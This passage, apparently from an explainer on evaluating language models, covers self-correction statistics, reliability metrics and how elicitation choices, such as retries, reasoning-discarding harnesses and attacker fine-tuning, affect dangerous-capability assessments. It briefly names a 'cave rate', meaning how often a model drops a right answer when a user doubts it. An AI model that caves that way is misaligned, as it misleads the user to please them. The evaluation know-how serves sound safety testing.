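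With the neutral request, the model fixes 50 answers and spoils 40, a net gain of 10. The standard error of that difference is about √(50 + 40), or 9.5, so the gain could easily be luck. With the larger budget, the model fixes 90 and spoils 40. That gain of 50 is more than four standard errors, so it is almost certainly real. It still might not be self-correction, because the model may solve more problems when it can write more. To test this, the table would need results from a second fresh attempt with the same larger budget, the comparison missing from Lee's experiments.

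In the reasoning row, the model never sees its default answer, so the "correction rate" only counts questions that it now gets right. The last row measures how well the model repairs errors once something else has helped to detect them. If the rate there is much higher than in the review rows, the model's main weakness is probably that it doesn't notice its mistakes. The break-even rule applies to every row, so the gains may not carry over to easier questions, where the model has more right answers that it could change to wrong ones.

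To measure reliability, a developer should use the row that matches the product, which is the default row for a chatbot that answers immediately and the reasoning row for one that always reasons first. The developer should count refusals and cut-off answers as failures. An average doesn't show how often the model contradicts itself, so the developer should also report the share of questions it gets right on every one of several tries. If users often challenge the answers, the developer should include the cave rate under review, which measures how often a doubtful user will talk the model out of a right answer.

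When assessing possible danger, the relevant row is the highest one that a realistic attacker could reach. Many attackers can check results themselves, for example by running a program to see whether it works. If a model succeeds at such a task only 5% of the time, which would make it useless as a product, 100 independent attempts will still produce at least one success 99.4% of the time (1 − 0.95^100). Accuracy on the first try matters more when a failed attempt would alert the victim or the attacker can't try again.

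Missed corrections could distort a danger assessment most when a model works alone on long tasks. In the two-state model of slips and recoveries, a lower chance of recovery sharply reduces the time the agent spends on track. A harness that discards the agent's reasoning between steps might lower that chance and so make a capable agent look harmless.

Testers should add a row for further training if attackers could do that training themselves. Anyone with the computers and skill can train an openly released model further, but for a closed model it depends on what fine-tuning the company offers. The cost column also needs updating as prices fall, because a setup that is too expensive for most attackers today may soon become affordable.
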